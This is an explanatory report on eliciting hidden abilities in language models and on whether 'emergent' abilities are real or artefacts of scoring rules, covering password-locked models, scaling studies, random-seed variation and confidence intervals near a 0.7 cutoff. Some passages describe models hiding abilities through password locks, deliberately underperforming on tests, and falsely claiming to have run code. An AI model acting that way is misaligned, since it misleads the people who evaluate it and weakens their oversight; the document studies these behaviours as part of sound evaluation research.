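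Experiments with several families of models support the theory. *Bits That Count* (2026) finds that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and in many cases only a few bits from a single example. Donoway and colleagues report that training a small set of parameters starts to do worse than full fine-tuning at around 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter when it elicits an ability, and at more than 1 bit per parameter when it teaches one. For 10,000 parameters, that would be 100 to 1,000 bits for eliciting and over 10,000 for teaching.

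The most convincing experiment changed what the model knew beforehand. The researchers first taught a model a related skill, such as multiplication written with an operator sign. Training it on a later task, which had looked like teaching, then looked more like eliciting, and the information required fell by a factor of about 10 to 100. Task difficulty can't explain the drop, because the task stayed the same.

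### One missing step

Suppose a model can multiply single digits and add, but never shifts the second row in long multiplication. Asked for 37 × 24, it works out 37 × 4 = 148 and 37 × 2 = 74, adds them and answers 222. Ten training examples, or one line in the prompt about writing a zero at the end of the second row, might correct the error and raise the score on such problems from near zero to near one. It would be unclear whether the training had elicited multiplication or taught it.

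Judged by the amount of information added, this is close to eliciting, because one short rule produced a very large improvement. But it also resembles teaching, because the model had no working method for multiplication before, and a prompt containing the rule looks like a small version of the French dictionary. Both descriptions are accurate, because the model lacked only one component of the ability, and training it on that component made the whole ability available.

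Whether to call the ability hidden or missing depends on the purpose. The ability was absent from what pretraining produced, but for someone judging what an attacker could do with the model, it is practically present, since the missing rule takes almost no effort to add. A tester can report both by testing each component separately and stating how much it took to join them. However, a missing step is not always easy to supply. If the model lacked an unpublished fact, one line would still be enough, but an attacker might not be able to write it.

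### Do natural cases behave like artificial ones?

Greenblatt and colleagues give several reasons for caution about their own models. A password is a very simple condition, while a natural ability may depend on context in complicated ways. They also trained the strong model specifically on the task, which may have made the hidden ability unusually easy to bring out. The weak answers imitated good ones, so reinforcement learning had some successes to build on.

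One experiment tested one of these concerns with small models of 18 million parameters that learned to apply sequences of simple functions to numbers. Some were locked from the start of training, and others learned the task fully before fine-tuning locked them. Those locked from the start needed two to four times as many examples to unlock, though the number was still small. The circuit-broken models of Hofstätter and colleagues were also harder to unlock. The original experiments, where a single demonstration was enough, may therefore be near the easy end of the range. Some natural cases are easy too. For example, GPT-4o's chess improved greatly after three worked examples in the prompt.

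Image models can have hidden abilities that nobody hid deliberately. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small image generators on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones, which were not in the training set. With ordinary prompts, some runs succeeded after about 8,000 training steps and others never did.

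The researchers also tried strengthening the "blue" component in the model's internal representation of the prompt. This worked in every run from about 6,000 steps, as did exaggerating the colour values in the prompt. Neither method worked much earlier, so the intervention did not simply supply the answer. The model apparently had to learn to separate colour from size before strengthening blue could help. In a test with photographs of faces, the training set contained no women in hats. Ordinary prompts never produced them within two million steps, but internal intervention did.

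Park and colleagues suggest that generative models in general acquire hidden abilities suddenly, before plain prompts can elicit them. Their evidence comes mainly from toy pictures with two or three simple properties. A language model's ability to write a legal argument may not correspond to a single internal direction that a researcher could strengthen, and the failure of steering in *The Elicitation Game* is a reason not to assume it does.

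There is evidence of natural hidden behaviours in large language models. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) studied an open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, that sometimes claims to have run code it did not run. An earlier search had found prompts that caused this, but none that made the model lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues updated only 5 per cent of the parameters in a small add-on to the network, the false claims reached 64 per cent of the level produced by training the whole add-on, while the other two behaviours stayed at zero.

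The study concerns how readily a model does something, not whether it can. Kane and colleagues also trained Google's Gemma 3 to show distress, which it tends to do in long conversations, and to answer English questions in Greek. The Greek answers took at least 25 per cent of the parameters, compared with 5 per cent for distress, although the model could presumably write Greek already. A behaviour that takes more parameters to train may therefore be one the model can already produce but rarely does.

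### What a failed elicitation shows

Failure to draw out an ability is evidence that it is missing only if the method would probably have worked on a hidden one. Reinforcement learning did poorly on some password-locked mathematics models, even though the password would have revealed the ability, because their answers without it were almost never right and so there was little to reward. Demonstrations by a weaker model also left much of the hidden ability unused. Greenblatt and colleagues say this weakens the conclusions from one of Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, because the demonstrations in that test came from an earlier version of Claude.

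When a method fails to find an ability, the failure is stronger evidence that the ability is missing if the method is more reliable. Suppose the tester initially thinks an ability is equally likely to be hidden or missing, and the method never produces an ability the model lacks. If the method finds 90 per cent of hidden abilities, a failure lowers the chance that this one is hidden to 0.05/0.55, or about 9 per cent. If it finds only 40 per cent, the chance is still 0.30/0.80, or about 38 per cent.

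Testers can estimate this reliability by locking a similar ability in a copy of the same model and trying to recover it with the same method and budget. The estimate will probably be too high because artificially locked abilities are easier to recover. It also doesn't cover models that deliberately do badly on tests (sandbagging) or models trained to resist fine-tuning.

### What would show that 0.12 is too low

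For Test C, several results would be evidence that the model can do more than its score suggests:

- **Correct answers in the wrong form.** Someone reads the 176 failed responses and finds right answers that the scoring rule rejected. Fine-tuning on deliberately shuffled answers is another check, since it teaches the format and nothing else. If the score rises anyway, format was part of the problem.
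- **Success on other attempts.** Over repeated runs, the model solves many questions that it failed the first time.
- **A better prompt.** A new prompt that contains no method for solving the questions raises the score on a fresh set. A rise from 0.12 to 0.25, with 200 questions in each set, would be more than three standard errors.
- **A few demonstrations.** Five worked answers raise the score sharply on questions about other material, and do little for a control model that lacks the ability.
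- **Falling EDL per example.** The test loss drops a long way, most of the drop comes from the first few examples, and the pattern holds when only the answer tokens count.

The control model is especially important here because the model in the example had practised only the component skills of Test C, so demonstrations could be supplying the step that joins them. If five demonstrations raised the model's score from 0.12 to 0.50 and the control's from 0.10 to 0.13, the ability was probably hidden, or very nearly complete. If both models rose to 0.30, they were learning something from the demonstrations, perhaps only the format. If the score rose slowly over 5,000 examples while EDL per example also rose, 0.12 was probably a fair measure of what the model could do before the extra training.

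## Three meanings of "emergent" and the dispute over sudden jumps

In the first section's detection procedure, an ability is emergent if the model has it although nobody trained for it. Researchers also use the word for an ability that appears suddenly as models get larger, and for one that nobody predicted. People easily confuse these meanings because the best-known early examples seemed to fit all three, but an ability can fit only one.

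| Case | Sharp with scale | Not predicted | Not trained for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits in sets, where one mistake fails the whole set | Yes | No | No |
| Medical questions on which a model trained for medicine scores 0.80, after its developer forecast 0.65 | No | Yes | No |
| Swedish proverbs and their German equivalents | No | No | Yes |

The digit example comes from an experiment in which researchers trained image classifiers to recognise digits, then deliberately chose a scoring rule that would produce a jump. In the medical example, which is invented, each larger version of the model does slightly better than the one before, but all of them beat the forecast. The proverb example is a task in BIG-bench, a public collection of tests from 2022. Scores on that task rose steadily with model size, and probably no developer had targeted it.

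### Abilities that small models lack

The best-known definition comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. *Emergence* (2025), a survey of the concept across several sciences, counts more than 5,500 citations of the paper. The definition goes back to the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different" and to the general idea that enough change in quantity can produce a change in kind.

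If an ability is emergent in this sense, its score stays near chance over a wide range of scales and then rises well above it. One of the paper's examples is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. The table shows the scale at which the scores of two model families, OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA, first rose above zero.

| Family | Largest model still near zero | Next size up, clearly above zero |
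|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion parameters, 1.2 × 10²² operations | 13 billion parameters, 2.3 × 10²² operations |
| LaMDA | 29 billion parameters, 2.3 × 10²² operations | 68 billion parameters, about 10²³ operations |

GPT-3's arithmetic scores jumped with only a doubling of training compute. But the 29-billion-parameter LaMDA model used as much compute as the successful GPT-3 model and still scored near zero, so there is no single scale at which models become able to do arithmetic. Wei and colleagues make the same point with 14 BIG-bench tasks on which Google's PaLM beat chance at 62 billion parameters, while larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not. They suggest that better training data or a different design may explain the difference.

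Two of the researchers sorted the BIG-bench tasks by hand. They labelled 67 as emergent and nearly 60 as improving smoothly, and conceded that "near chance" is partly a matter of judgement. They found no clear pattern in which kinds of task showed sudden jumps in performance. For example, they labelled a task on Swahili and English proverbs as emergent, but not the one on Swedish and German proverbs.

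The definition concerns sharpness, but the paper also links it to the other two senses. It concludes that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models, and adds that the tasks were "not explicitly included in pre-training". Each claim needs its own evidence. A forecaster might predict a jump from something other than smaller models' scores, and the paper includes no search of the training data for material that could have given the models practice on these tasks.

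The history of one test, Word in Context, is better evidence of surprise. In this test, a model has to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size when given one example, and its developers wrote that they suspected the network's design or its training goal. Google later trained PaLM, which had a similar design and the same kind of goal, and its 540-billion-parameter version beat chance, so the developers' guess was wrong.

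It is less clear that the rise was sudden. PaLM came in only three sizes, and the largest used almost nine times as much computation as the middle one. A score that climbed gradually over that range would look like a jump on the graph, because there was no model in between.

### How steady progress can look like a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered a simpler explanation for many of the jumps, and the paper won an award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They argue that the models improve steadily and that the scoring rule creates the jump. For answers several tokens long, the argument runs as follows:

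1. The loss per token falls smoothly as models grow. As an illustration, they use loss = (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is a constant and α is a negative number.
2. Loss is −log p, so the probability of getting a single token right is p = e^(−loss), which rises smoothly too.
3. An exact-match rule gives credit only if all L tokens of the answer are right. If errors on different tokens are independent, the probability of that is p^L.
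4. When L is large, p^L stays close to zero until p is close to 1. A graph of exact-match scores is therefore flat for small models and rises for large ones, although p was rising all along.

The table works this out for an invented family of models in which the loss halves with every tenfold increase in size.

| Parameters | One token right (p) | All 5 tokens right | All 20 tokens right | Average wrong tokens out of 20 |
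|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.0000001 | 11.0 |
| 1 billion | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.0003 | 6.6 |
| 10 billion | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 3.6 |
| 100 billion | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 1.9 |
| 1 trillion | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.37 | 1.0 |

In the column for 20 tokens alone, scores stay at or near zero, and then the ability seems to appear suddenly. The last column describes the same answers and shows steady progress from the start.

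Under this formula, a longer answer moves the curve towards larger models without making it steeper, when model size is on a logarithmic scale. In the table, going from 5 to 20 tokens shifts every score down by two rows, so a model needs a hundred times as many parameters to reach the same score. The flat stretch then covers more of the tested model sizes.

The number of test items also matters. On a test with 100 items, the smallest possible score above zero is 0.01, so the two smallest models in the table would almost certainly score exactly zero on 20-token answers. A tester could easily conclude that these models had no ability at all.

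Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not really independent, which could change the score a great deal. Suppose per-token accuracy p is 0.8 and answers have five tokens. Independent errors give an exact-match score of 0.33. With the same p, the score is 0.80 if the model gets four-fifths of the questions entirely right and the rest entirely wrong, and zero if it makes exactly one mistake in every answer. Whether p^L is a good approximation therefore needs to be checked for each task.

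Multiple-choice tests need a different version of the argument, since the answer can be a single letter. The usual rule gives full credit if the model assigns the right option the highest probability, and no credit otherwise. If that probability rises from 0.49 to 0.51 on a two-option question, the score goes from 0 to 1. However, a test averages over many questions, so its overall score jumps only if many of them switch from wrong to right at about the same model size, which the scoring rule alone does not explain.

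### Making jumps vanish and appear

The researchers tested the explanation on GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. They gave the models two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems, with two worked examples in the prompt. Under exact match, scores for four- and five-digit answers jumped as model size increased. When the researchers scored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to correct an answer, performance improved smoothly with size.

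They also generated more test questions so they could measure very low scores. Even the smallest models did better than chance under exact match, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly as p^L predicts. This is the strongest part of the evidence because it tests the formula without changing the scoring rule. However, the test covers only four model sizes, with a 26-fold gap between the largest two.

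Schaeffer and colleagues could not query most of the models tested on BIG-bench, so they worked from published results. To find jumps, they divided the total range of a model family's results by the typical step from one size to the next. Results of 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.43 would score 43, while 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 would score 4. At most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed possible jumps. Among the abilities Wei had labelled by hand, more than 92 per cent of the jumps occurred under two metrics, exact match and the all-or-nothing rule for multiple choice.

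The 92 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-bench results used those two metrics. If nearly every task used one of them, nearly every jump would occur under them whatever the cause. Several of the 39 metrics also look highly specialised, such as separate scores for different kinds of gender stereotype, so the absence of jumps under them is weak evidence about arithmetic or reasoning. A more direct check used LaMDA, whose outputs were public. On tasks where its multiple-choice score had jumped, the jump disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth.

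Some of the jumps may also be due to chance. BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, so about 88,000 graphs are possible. Some would probably show a jump by accident, just as a model that is only guessing will seem to have some abilities if it is given many tests.

Finally, the researchers produced "emergence" on purpose in image models, where nobody had reported it:

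- They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly.
- They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to classify handwritten characters. Accuracy on single characters rose steadily, but the share of sequences with every character right jumped.
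- They did the same with a simpler network and handwritten digits, giving credit only for sets of up to five digits with no mistakes.

These experiments prove that a scoring rule can create a jump on its own, but they do not show that it created any particular jump in a language model. Schaeffer and colleagues write that language models may still have emergent abilities. In a blunter account for Stanford HAI, Schaeffer said that larger models perform better, but that there was no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts".

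More recent models show the same effect. Alpay and Alakkad (2026), in *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, asked a group of weak to mid-range models for answers with several parts that a program could check. The score for getting every part right stayed near zero until one model succeeded, while a score with partial credit rose smoothly. They also derive the shift towards larger models described above. If an answer has k parts, the scale a model needs rises by a factor of k^(1/α), where α > 0 is the rate at which errors fall with scale.

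### When only a complete answer is useful

Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work fully dispelled the idea of emergence. One objection is that people need a model's whole answer to be right. For example, 878 is a wrong answer to 37 × 24 even though two of its three digits are correct. Wei and colleagues consider exact match the only sensible measure for unscrambling a word, because getting part of the word right does not partly solve the task.

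This is compatible with the metric argument. A model's accuracy per token can improve steadily while its usefulness changes quickly, as in the 20-token column of the table, and so can its danger. If an attack takes 20 steps and fails when any step goes wrong, a defender cares about the chance of completing all 20. Smooth growth in the underlying ability helps the defender only if someone was measuring the individual steps. Schaeffer and colleagues say that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences, and that people's judgements might have thresholds too.

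Partial credit doesn't always remove the jump either. Wei and colleagues tried other metrics on three tasks that required written answers, and the jumps remained. But two of those metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, can produce jumps of their own, even though they give partial credit for wording that matches reference answers. A standard form of BLEU gives zero to a perfect three-word answer because it has no four-word sequence to match. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, ROUGE fell steeply when the error rate per token rose only from 5 to 10 per cent.

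### Smooth afterwards, unknown beforehand

Another objection is that finding a smooth curve afterwards is different from predicting it. Wei and colleagues had already found that the loss on six emergent BIG-bench tasks improved even among small models whose scores were at chance, which supports the metric argument. But they could not predict from the loss when the scores would rise, and on three tasks the loss itself began to fall faster at about the scale where the scores rose.

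The formula p^L also magnifies forecasting errors. Suppose a developer expects the next model to get 95 per cent of tokens right, give or take two percentage points. For a 20-token answer, that gives an exact-match score of 0.36, with a range from 0.23 to 0.54.

The GPT-3 experiments were partly predictive, since accuracy on short answers indicated how accuracy would fall on longer ones. But they did not use small models to forecast the performance of a larger, untested one. The metric argument therefore gives a reason to think some jumps are predictable, but forecasters still have to show that they are. A later section covers their methods.

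### A threshold that survives a change of metric

Some abilities do seem to start at a definite point regardless of the metric. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained three models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each. They compared each model's pretraining loss with its scores on 12 benchmarks at regular points in training.

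On eight benchmarks, scores rose as soon as the loss began to fall. On the other four (MMLU, the Chinese exam test C-Eval, and the mathematics test GSM8K in English and Chinese), every model stayed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved gradually. Models of different sizes with the same loss had about the same score, so the ability depended more on how well a model had learned to predict text than on its size. Du and colleagues therefore propose redefining an emergent ability as one that models with higher pretraining loss lack and models with lower loss have.

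Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures. The probability that the models gave to the right option stayed flat until the same threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, which looks like the steady progress Schaeffer and colleagues reported for LaMDA, but Du and colleagues explain that it may not be.

The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct values, which are 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, so lower scores are better. A model that can't tell which of four options is right and gives each a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. If it instead gives 0.7 to a random option and 0.1 to each of the others, it averages 1.02. Spreading its probabilities evenly would therefore improve its score from 1.02 to 0.75 without making it any better at identifying the right option. In the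 experiment, the score before the threshold was never better than 0.75. Some of LaMDA's smooth improvement could have had a similar cause, especially as Wei and colleagues had noticed that larger LaMDA models gave less extreme probabilities.

The graphs show a flat line that starts to climb, not a sudden leap to a high score. The researchers applied continuous measures only to the two multiple-choice exams, so exact-match scoring could still explain part of the mathematics results. The loss threshold of 2.2 applies only to their mixture of training text, because losses on different texts are not comparable. Practice with multiple-choice questions also lets much smaller models beat chance on MMLU, so the threshold may partly mark the point at which a model learns to answer by choosing a letter.

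### The same training with different luck

Nearly all graphs of score against scale show one model at each size, because large training runs are expensive. But a random seed determines each network's starting weights and the order of its training data, so another seed would have produced a somewhat different model. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained many small models that differed only in their seed, in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*.

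One experiment trained transformers to add numbers with up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 random seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, those that had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and those that had not, with few in between. As the networks grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success at a certain size, while the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually.

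This can produce a jump on a graph. Suppose a failed run scores 0.05 and a successful one 0.90.

| Model size | Share of runs that succeed | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 20% | 0.22 |
| Medium | 40% | 0.39 |
| Large | 60% | 0.56 |
| Very large | 80% | 0.73 |

The average rises in even steps, but a researcher who trains one model of each size will see only scores of 0.05 or 0.90, never an average like 0.39 or 0.56. The chance of seeing a single clean jump from low to high is about 54 per cent, and its position would depend on luck.

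Zhao and colleagues checked whether the two groups were a product of exact-match scoring. They replaced it with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token of the answer, and still found two groups. A jump between two individual models can therefore reflect a real difference in whether they have learned the method, even though nothing special happens at that size.

Networks also needed a minimum size to handle the longer numbers. Those with one layer never managed it, although they were perfect on the lengths they had trained on. The two groups appeared suddenly once the network had enough layers, or enough attention heads (components explained below) in each layer. The network had to be larger still before most runs succeeded, so someone with one run per size could easily overestimate the size a model needs.

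The same thing happened in a test of English grammar. To turn "The cat that can swim is hungry" into a question, a speaker moves "is" to the front. A simpler but wrong rule moves the first auxiliary verb, which gives "Can the cat that swim is hungry?" The researchers trained small models on questions that fitted both rules, along with other sentences that favoured one rule or the other. They then tested the models on sentences for which the two rules give different questions. Although the six-layer models had the same training data, most scored 100 per cent and some scored zero. Three-layer models mostly scored around 70 per cent because they applied neither rule consistently.

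The researchers also tested a real language model, the open 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. They replaced parts of its last layers with random weights, repeating this 80 times for each mixture of training data, and then trained the resulting models further on news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 5 per cent of the mixture, most models scored almost zero. At 10 per cent, the models split into one group that scored near zero and another that scored 25 per cent or more. Above 20 per cent, all of them scored around the chance level or higher.

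A score near zero on a four-option test is well below the 25% expected from guessing, which means the model did not give valid answers. The split was therefore mainly between models that had learned to answer with a letter and models that had not, which makes it weaker evidence about knowledge or reasoning. Re-randomising the last layers stands in for training from scratch because it takes less compute, and the results may not carry over to the largest models.

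### What changes inside the model

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (June 2026), Baherwani, Chen and colleagues looked for the moment when an ability appears during training. They used Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints, in five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random starts for each size.

The tasks were simple ones that ordinary text gives practice in, such as repeating a sequence of numbers, continuing a numbered list, and working out from a sentence about John and Mary that John must be giving something to Mary. The researchers counted an ability as present once the model's most probable next token was correct.

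Abilities appeared at very different times in models that differed only in their random start, and some small models never acquired them. Larger models acquired them earlier on average. For repeating numbers, all ten models of each size succeeded at 160 and 410 million parameters. The probability of the right token stayed very low for most of the training before they succeeded, then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. Because the measure was the probability of a single-token answer, p^L cannot explain the jump.

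The cause seems to lie in attention, the part of a transformer that lets it use earlier tokens. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head computes an attention pattern, which is the weight it gives to every earlier token. When the ability to repeat numbers appeared, one head had begun to concentrate its weight on the previous token and another on the token to be copied. Before that, both had spread their weight almost evenly.

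To test whether these patterns mattered, the researchers ran the same prompt through the checkpoints just before and just after the jump. They copied the attention patterns of one head at a time from the later model into the earlier one, a technique called patching, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. They then patched up to 16 of the most helpful heads together, leaving the rest of the earlier model unchanged, and recovered most of the gain.

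The earlier model therefore already had most of what it needed but lacked a way to find the relevant tokens. This resembles the multiplication example in the previous section, where one missing step kept the score near zero. The researchers picked the heads by their effect on the same prompt they used to measure the recovery, so the result shows that these patterns were enough, but not that the model would have to learn exactly those.

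In a further experiment, small networks had to learn how rows of coloured cells change when each cell's next colour depends on the cells around it. With rows of 512 cells, they made no progress in 10,000 training steps. When the researchers pushed the attention heads towards the right cells, the networks learned almost at once. Adding heads also helped, perhaps because each head can learn useful patterns separately. This would explain why larger models tend to acquire abilities sooner.

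The study may also explain the two groups that Zhao and colleagues found. If each model learns a pattern at a random moment, only some will have learned it by the end of training. A larger model learns it sooner on average, so more runs succeed before training stops.

All the Pythia models had under half a billion parameters, and copying numbers is much simpler than writing software. Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether the findings extend to larger models and more sophisticated abilities. Most of the analysis also uses a single prompt per task. When the researchers tried other prompts for the copying task, the ability appeared at different times depending on the prompt. A score averaged over a whole test would rise more gradually than the probability of one answer, and an ability that combines many such patterns might rise more gradually still.

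### Which sense each finding supports

| Evidence | Sharp with scale | Not predicted | Not trained for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Many scores jump between the sizes tested | Extrapolating small models' scores fails | Assumed, without checking the training data |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | The scoring rule can explain many jumps | Smoother measures may allow forecasts | Not tested |
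| Du and colleagues | Two exams show a threshold under continuous measures | The researchers found the threshold after training | Not tested |
| Zhao and colleagues | Single runs jump, while the share of successes mostly changes gradually | One run per size is a poor guide | No, the models trained on addition and grammar |
| Baherwani and colleagues | Jumps occur during training, and larger models make them earlier | The timing varies with the random start | Not exercises, but common in text |

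The scoring rule probably explains much of the sharpness in the early graphs, particularly for long answers and exact-match scoring, but not all of it, since some jumps in small models also appear in the probability of a single token. For the largest models, nobody has published enough repeated training runs to separate real jumps from luck.

There is better evidence that abilities were hard to predict, but that difficulty depends on the forecasting method as well as the model. An ability can stop being emergent in this sense when someone finds a better method, even if the model hasn't changed.

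None of these studies was designed to find abilities that training had not prepared the models for, and a sudden jump in performance is poor evidence of such an ability. The addition models' performance jumped on a task that made up nearly all of their training. Performance on the Swedish and German proverbs task improved smoothly, although probably nobody had trained the models for it.

The three invented test results come from one model, with no smaller versions for comparison and no forecast, so they cannot show that any of the abilities appeared suddenly or unpredictably. The tester can call the ability in Test A emergent only in the sense that nobody trained for it. The evidence for that is the list of training tasks, whatever the score.

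## Why a score above 0.7 does not show that a capability is emergent

The case for the cutoff in the first section's detection procedure runs as follows:

1. A model that scores above 0.7 on a test is competent at the task.
2. The developer did not train the model for that task.
3. The model is therefore competent at something nobody trained it to do, so the capability is emergent.

If "emergent" means only "not trained for", a capability is emergent when the model has it and was not trained for it. A score above 0.7 supports only the first claim, that the model has the capability. Even that support can be weak, because 0.7 can mean real skill on one test and modest skill on another, and a model can pass the cutoff by luck or because the tester changed a setting. The second claim depends on a list of training tasks, which may leave out closely related practice, and a test score cannot show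 whether the list is complete.

A cutoff of 0.7 also misses weak abilities. If a model answers 12 per cent of very hard questions correctly without any relevant training, it has an untrained ability, though an unreliable one. To show this, the tester needs evidence that the model scores higher than a model without the ability would, and a score far below 0.7 may be enough.

### Correcting for guesses

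A model that guesses on a yes/no test scores about 0.5, so a score of 0.7 is only partly due to skill. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. If the chance level is c, its score will be

s = k + (1 − k) × c

Solving for k gives the chance-corrected score, (s − c)/(1 − c). It is 0 for a model that only guesses and 1 for a perfect one.

| Form of question | Chance level | Chance-corrected value of a 0.7 score | Score needed for a corrected 0.7 |
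|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Four options | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.775 |
| Open answer | About 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The procedure therefore requires much less skill on yes/no tests than on open questions. For the three invented tests, the corrected scores are 0.48 for Test A, 0.40 for Test B and 0.12 for Test C. Test A still leads, but its margin over Test B shrinks from 0.19 to 0.08, and all three scores are well below 0.7.

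The correction is rough because it treats each answer as either known or a blind guess. A model that ruled out two of the four options on every question, and then guessed, would score 0.50, or 0.33 after correction, without narrowing any question to one answer. The correction also ignores difficulty. A corrected 0.48 on easy yes/no questions may show less ability than 0.12 on open questions that most experts cannot answer.

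Extra attempts raise the chance level too. With two independent attempts at each yes/no question, or five at each four-option question, random guessing would score about 0.75 and usually pass the cutoff.

### Small differences that change the label

Suppose a test requires five-token answers and gives credit only when all five tokens are right, and suppose errors on different tokens are independent. A model that gets 93 per cent of tokens right will score 0.93⁵, or 0.696, and one that gets 94 per cent right will score 0.734. Only the second model's ability would count as emergent under the procedure, although their token accuracy differs by one percentage point. This illustrates, on a small scale, the argument that scoring rules can create jumps. With twenty-token answers, the same models would score 0.23 and 0.29, both well below the cutoff.

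The number of attempts allowed can change whether a capability is labelled emergent, even when the model stays the same. If a model solves each question on 20 per cent of its attempts, it will solve 67 per cent of the questions within five attempts and 74 per cent within six. Under a 0.7 cutoff, the capability would count as emergent only if the tester allowed at least six attempts.

Real tests have similar problems. In April 2026, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview how much successive models could speed up a kernel, a small low-level program. A 200-fold speedup counted as eight hours of skilled human work, and a 300-fold speedup as 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup with the standard harness, just short of the eight-hour threshold, and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental harness, well past the 40-hour threshold.

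### Noise near the cutoff

Test A has only 50 questions, so its score of 0.74 has a wide margin of error. The usual 95 per cent range, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is 0.62 to 0.86.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that error ranges based on the central limit theorem (CLT) are too narrow on small tests. In simulations with 100 questions, ranges meant to contain the true score 95 per cent of the time did so only 92.5 per cent of the time. The method fails completely when a model answers every question correctly, because the standard error is then zero. A perfect score on 20 questions therefore appears to prove that the model never makes a mistake.

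They recommend Bayesian ranges or the Wilson interval, which is

(s + z²/2n ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where s is the score, n is the number of questions, and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. After 20 right answers out of 20, it runs from 0.84 to 1. The table gives the Wilson intervals for the invented tests.

| Test | Score | 95% interval | Corrected score | 95% interval, corrected |
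|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.74 | 0.60 to 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.21 to 0.68 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.48 to 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.31 to 0.49 |
| C | 0.12 | 0.08 to 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.08 to 0.17 |

The true score on Test A could easily be below 0.7. The chance of this is about 30 per cent, assuming every true score from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely before the test. Correcting for chance doubles the width of Test A's interval, because on a yes/no test the correction turns a one-point difference in score into a two-point difference. The corrected interval for Test B lies entirely inside the one for Test A, so these results do not show which ability is stronger.

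Even if Test A was one of 40 tests, pure guessing is still a poor explanation for its score. The score is therefore strong evidence that the model beats chance, but only weak evidence that it beats 0.7.

A model whose true score was exactly 0.74 would score 0.7 or lower on about 31 per cent of 50-question tests. Two testers who each wrote a fresh set of questions would disagree about whether to call the capability emergent roughly 43 per cent of the time. The test would need about 460 questions to reduce the margin of error to 0.04, the distance between the true score and the cutoff.

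### What a yes/no label leaves out

On a test with 200 questions, a model that scores 0.71 gets only four more right answers than one that scores 0.69, but a cutoff of 0.7 labels the capability emergent only in the higher-scoring model. A model that scores 0.99 gets the same label as the one at 0.71, despite having 56 more right answers. Anyone who sees only the labels will think the 0.71 model is closer to the 0.99 model than to the 0.69 model.

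Medical researchers know this problem well because they often divide patients into groups such as "high" and "normal" blood pressure. Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, warn that splitting a measurement at its median weakens a study about as much as discarding a third of the data. *Checking assumptions*, an article on the analysis of sex and gender in health research, gives an example in which the loss is 36 per cent, and adds that the loss grows as the split moves away from the mean.

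Suppose a researcher has scores from 30 models and wants to know whether an untrained ability is related to model size. If the scores are roughly normally distributed and the relationship is weak, pass/fail labels from a cutoff at the median give about as much information as the scores of 19 models. If the cutoff is one standard deviation above the average, as 0.7 might be on a hard test, the labels give about as much information as the scores of 13 models.

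A cutoff can also be applied earlier, when a grader decides whether each piece of work passes. *EverydayBench* (2026) tested AI agents on 77 everyday digital tasks, such as comparing products and planning trips. An AI judge scored each result, and the agent passed if the score was at least 85 per cent and no part of the work was seriously deficient. The researchers then recalculated the pass rates with other cutoffs for 19 combinations of agent and model.

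| Score needed to pass a task | All runs | Claude Opus 5.5 | Combinations with a pass rate above 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 53.9% | 85.7% | 4 |
| 80% | 44.1% | 75.3% | 2 |
| 85% | 31.7% | 54.5% | 0 |
| 90% | 18.4% | 33.8% | 0 |
| 95% | 7.4% | 11.7% | 0 |

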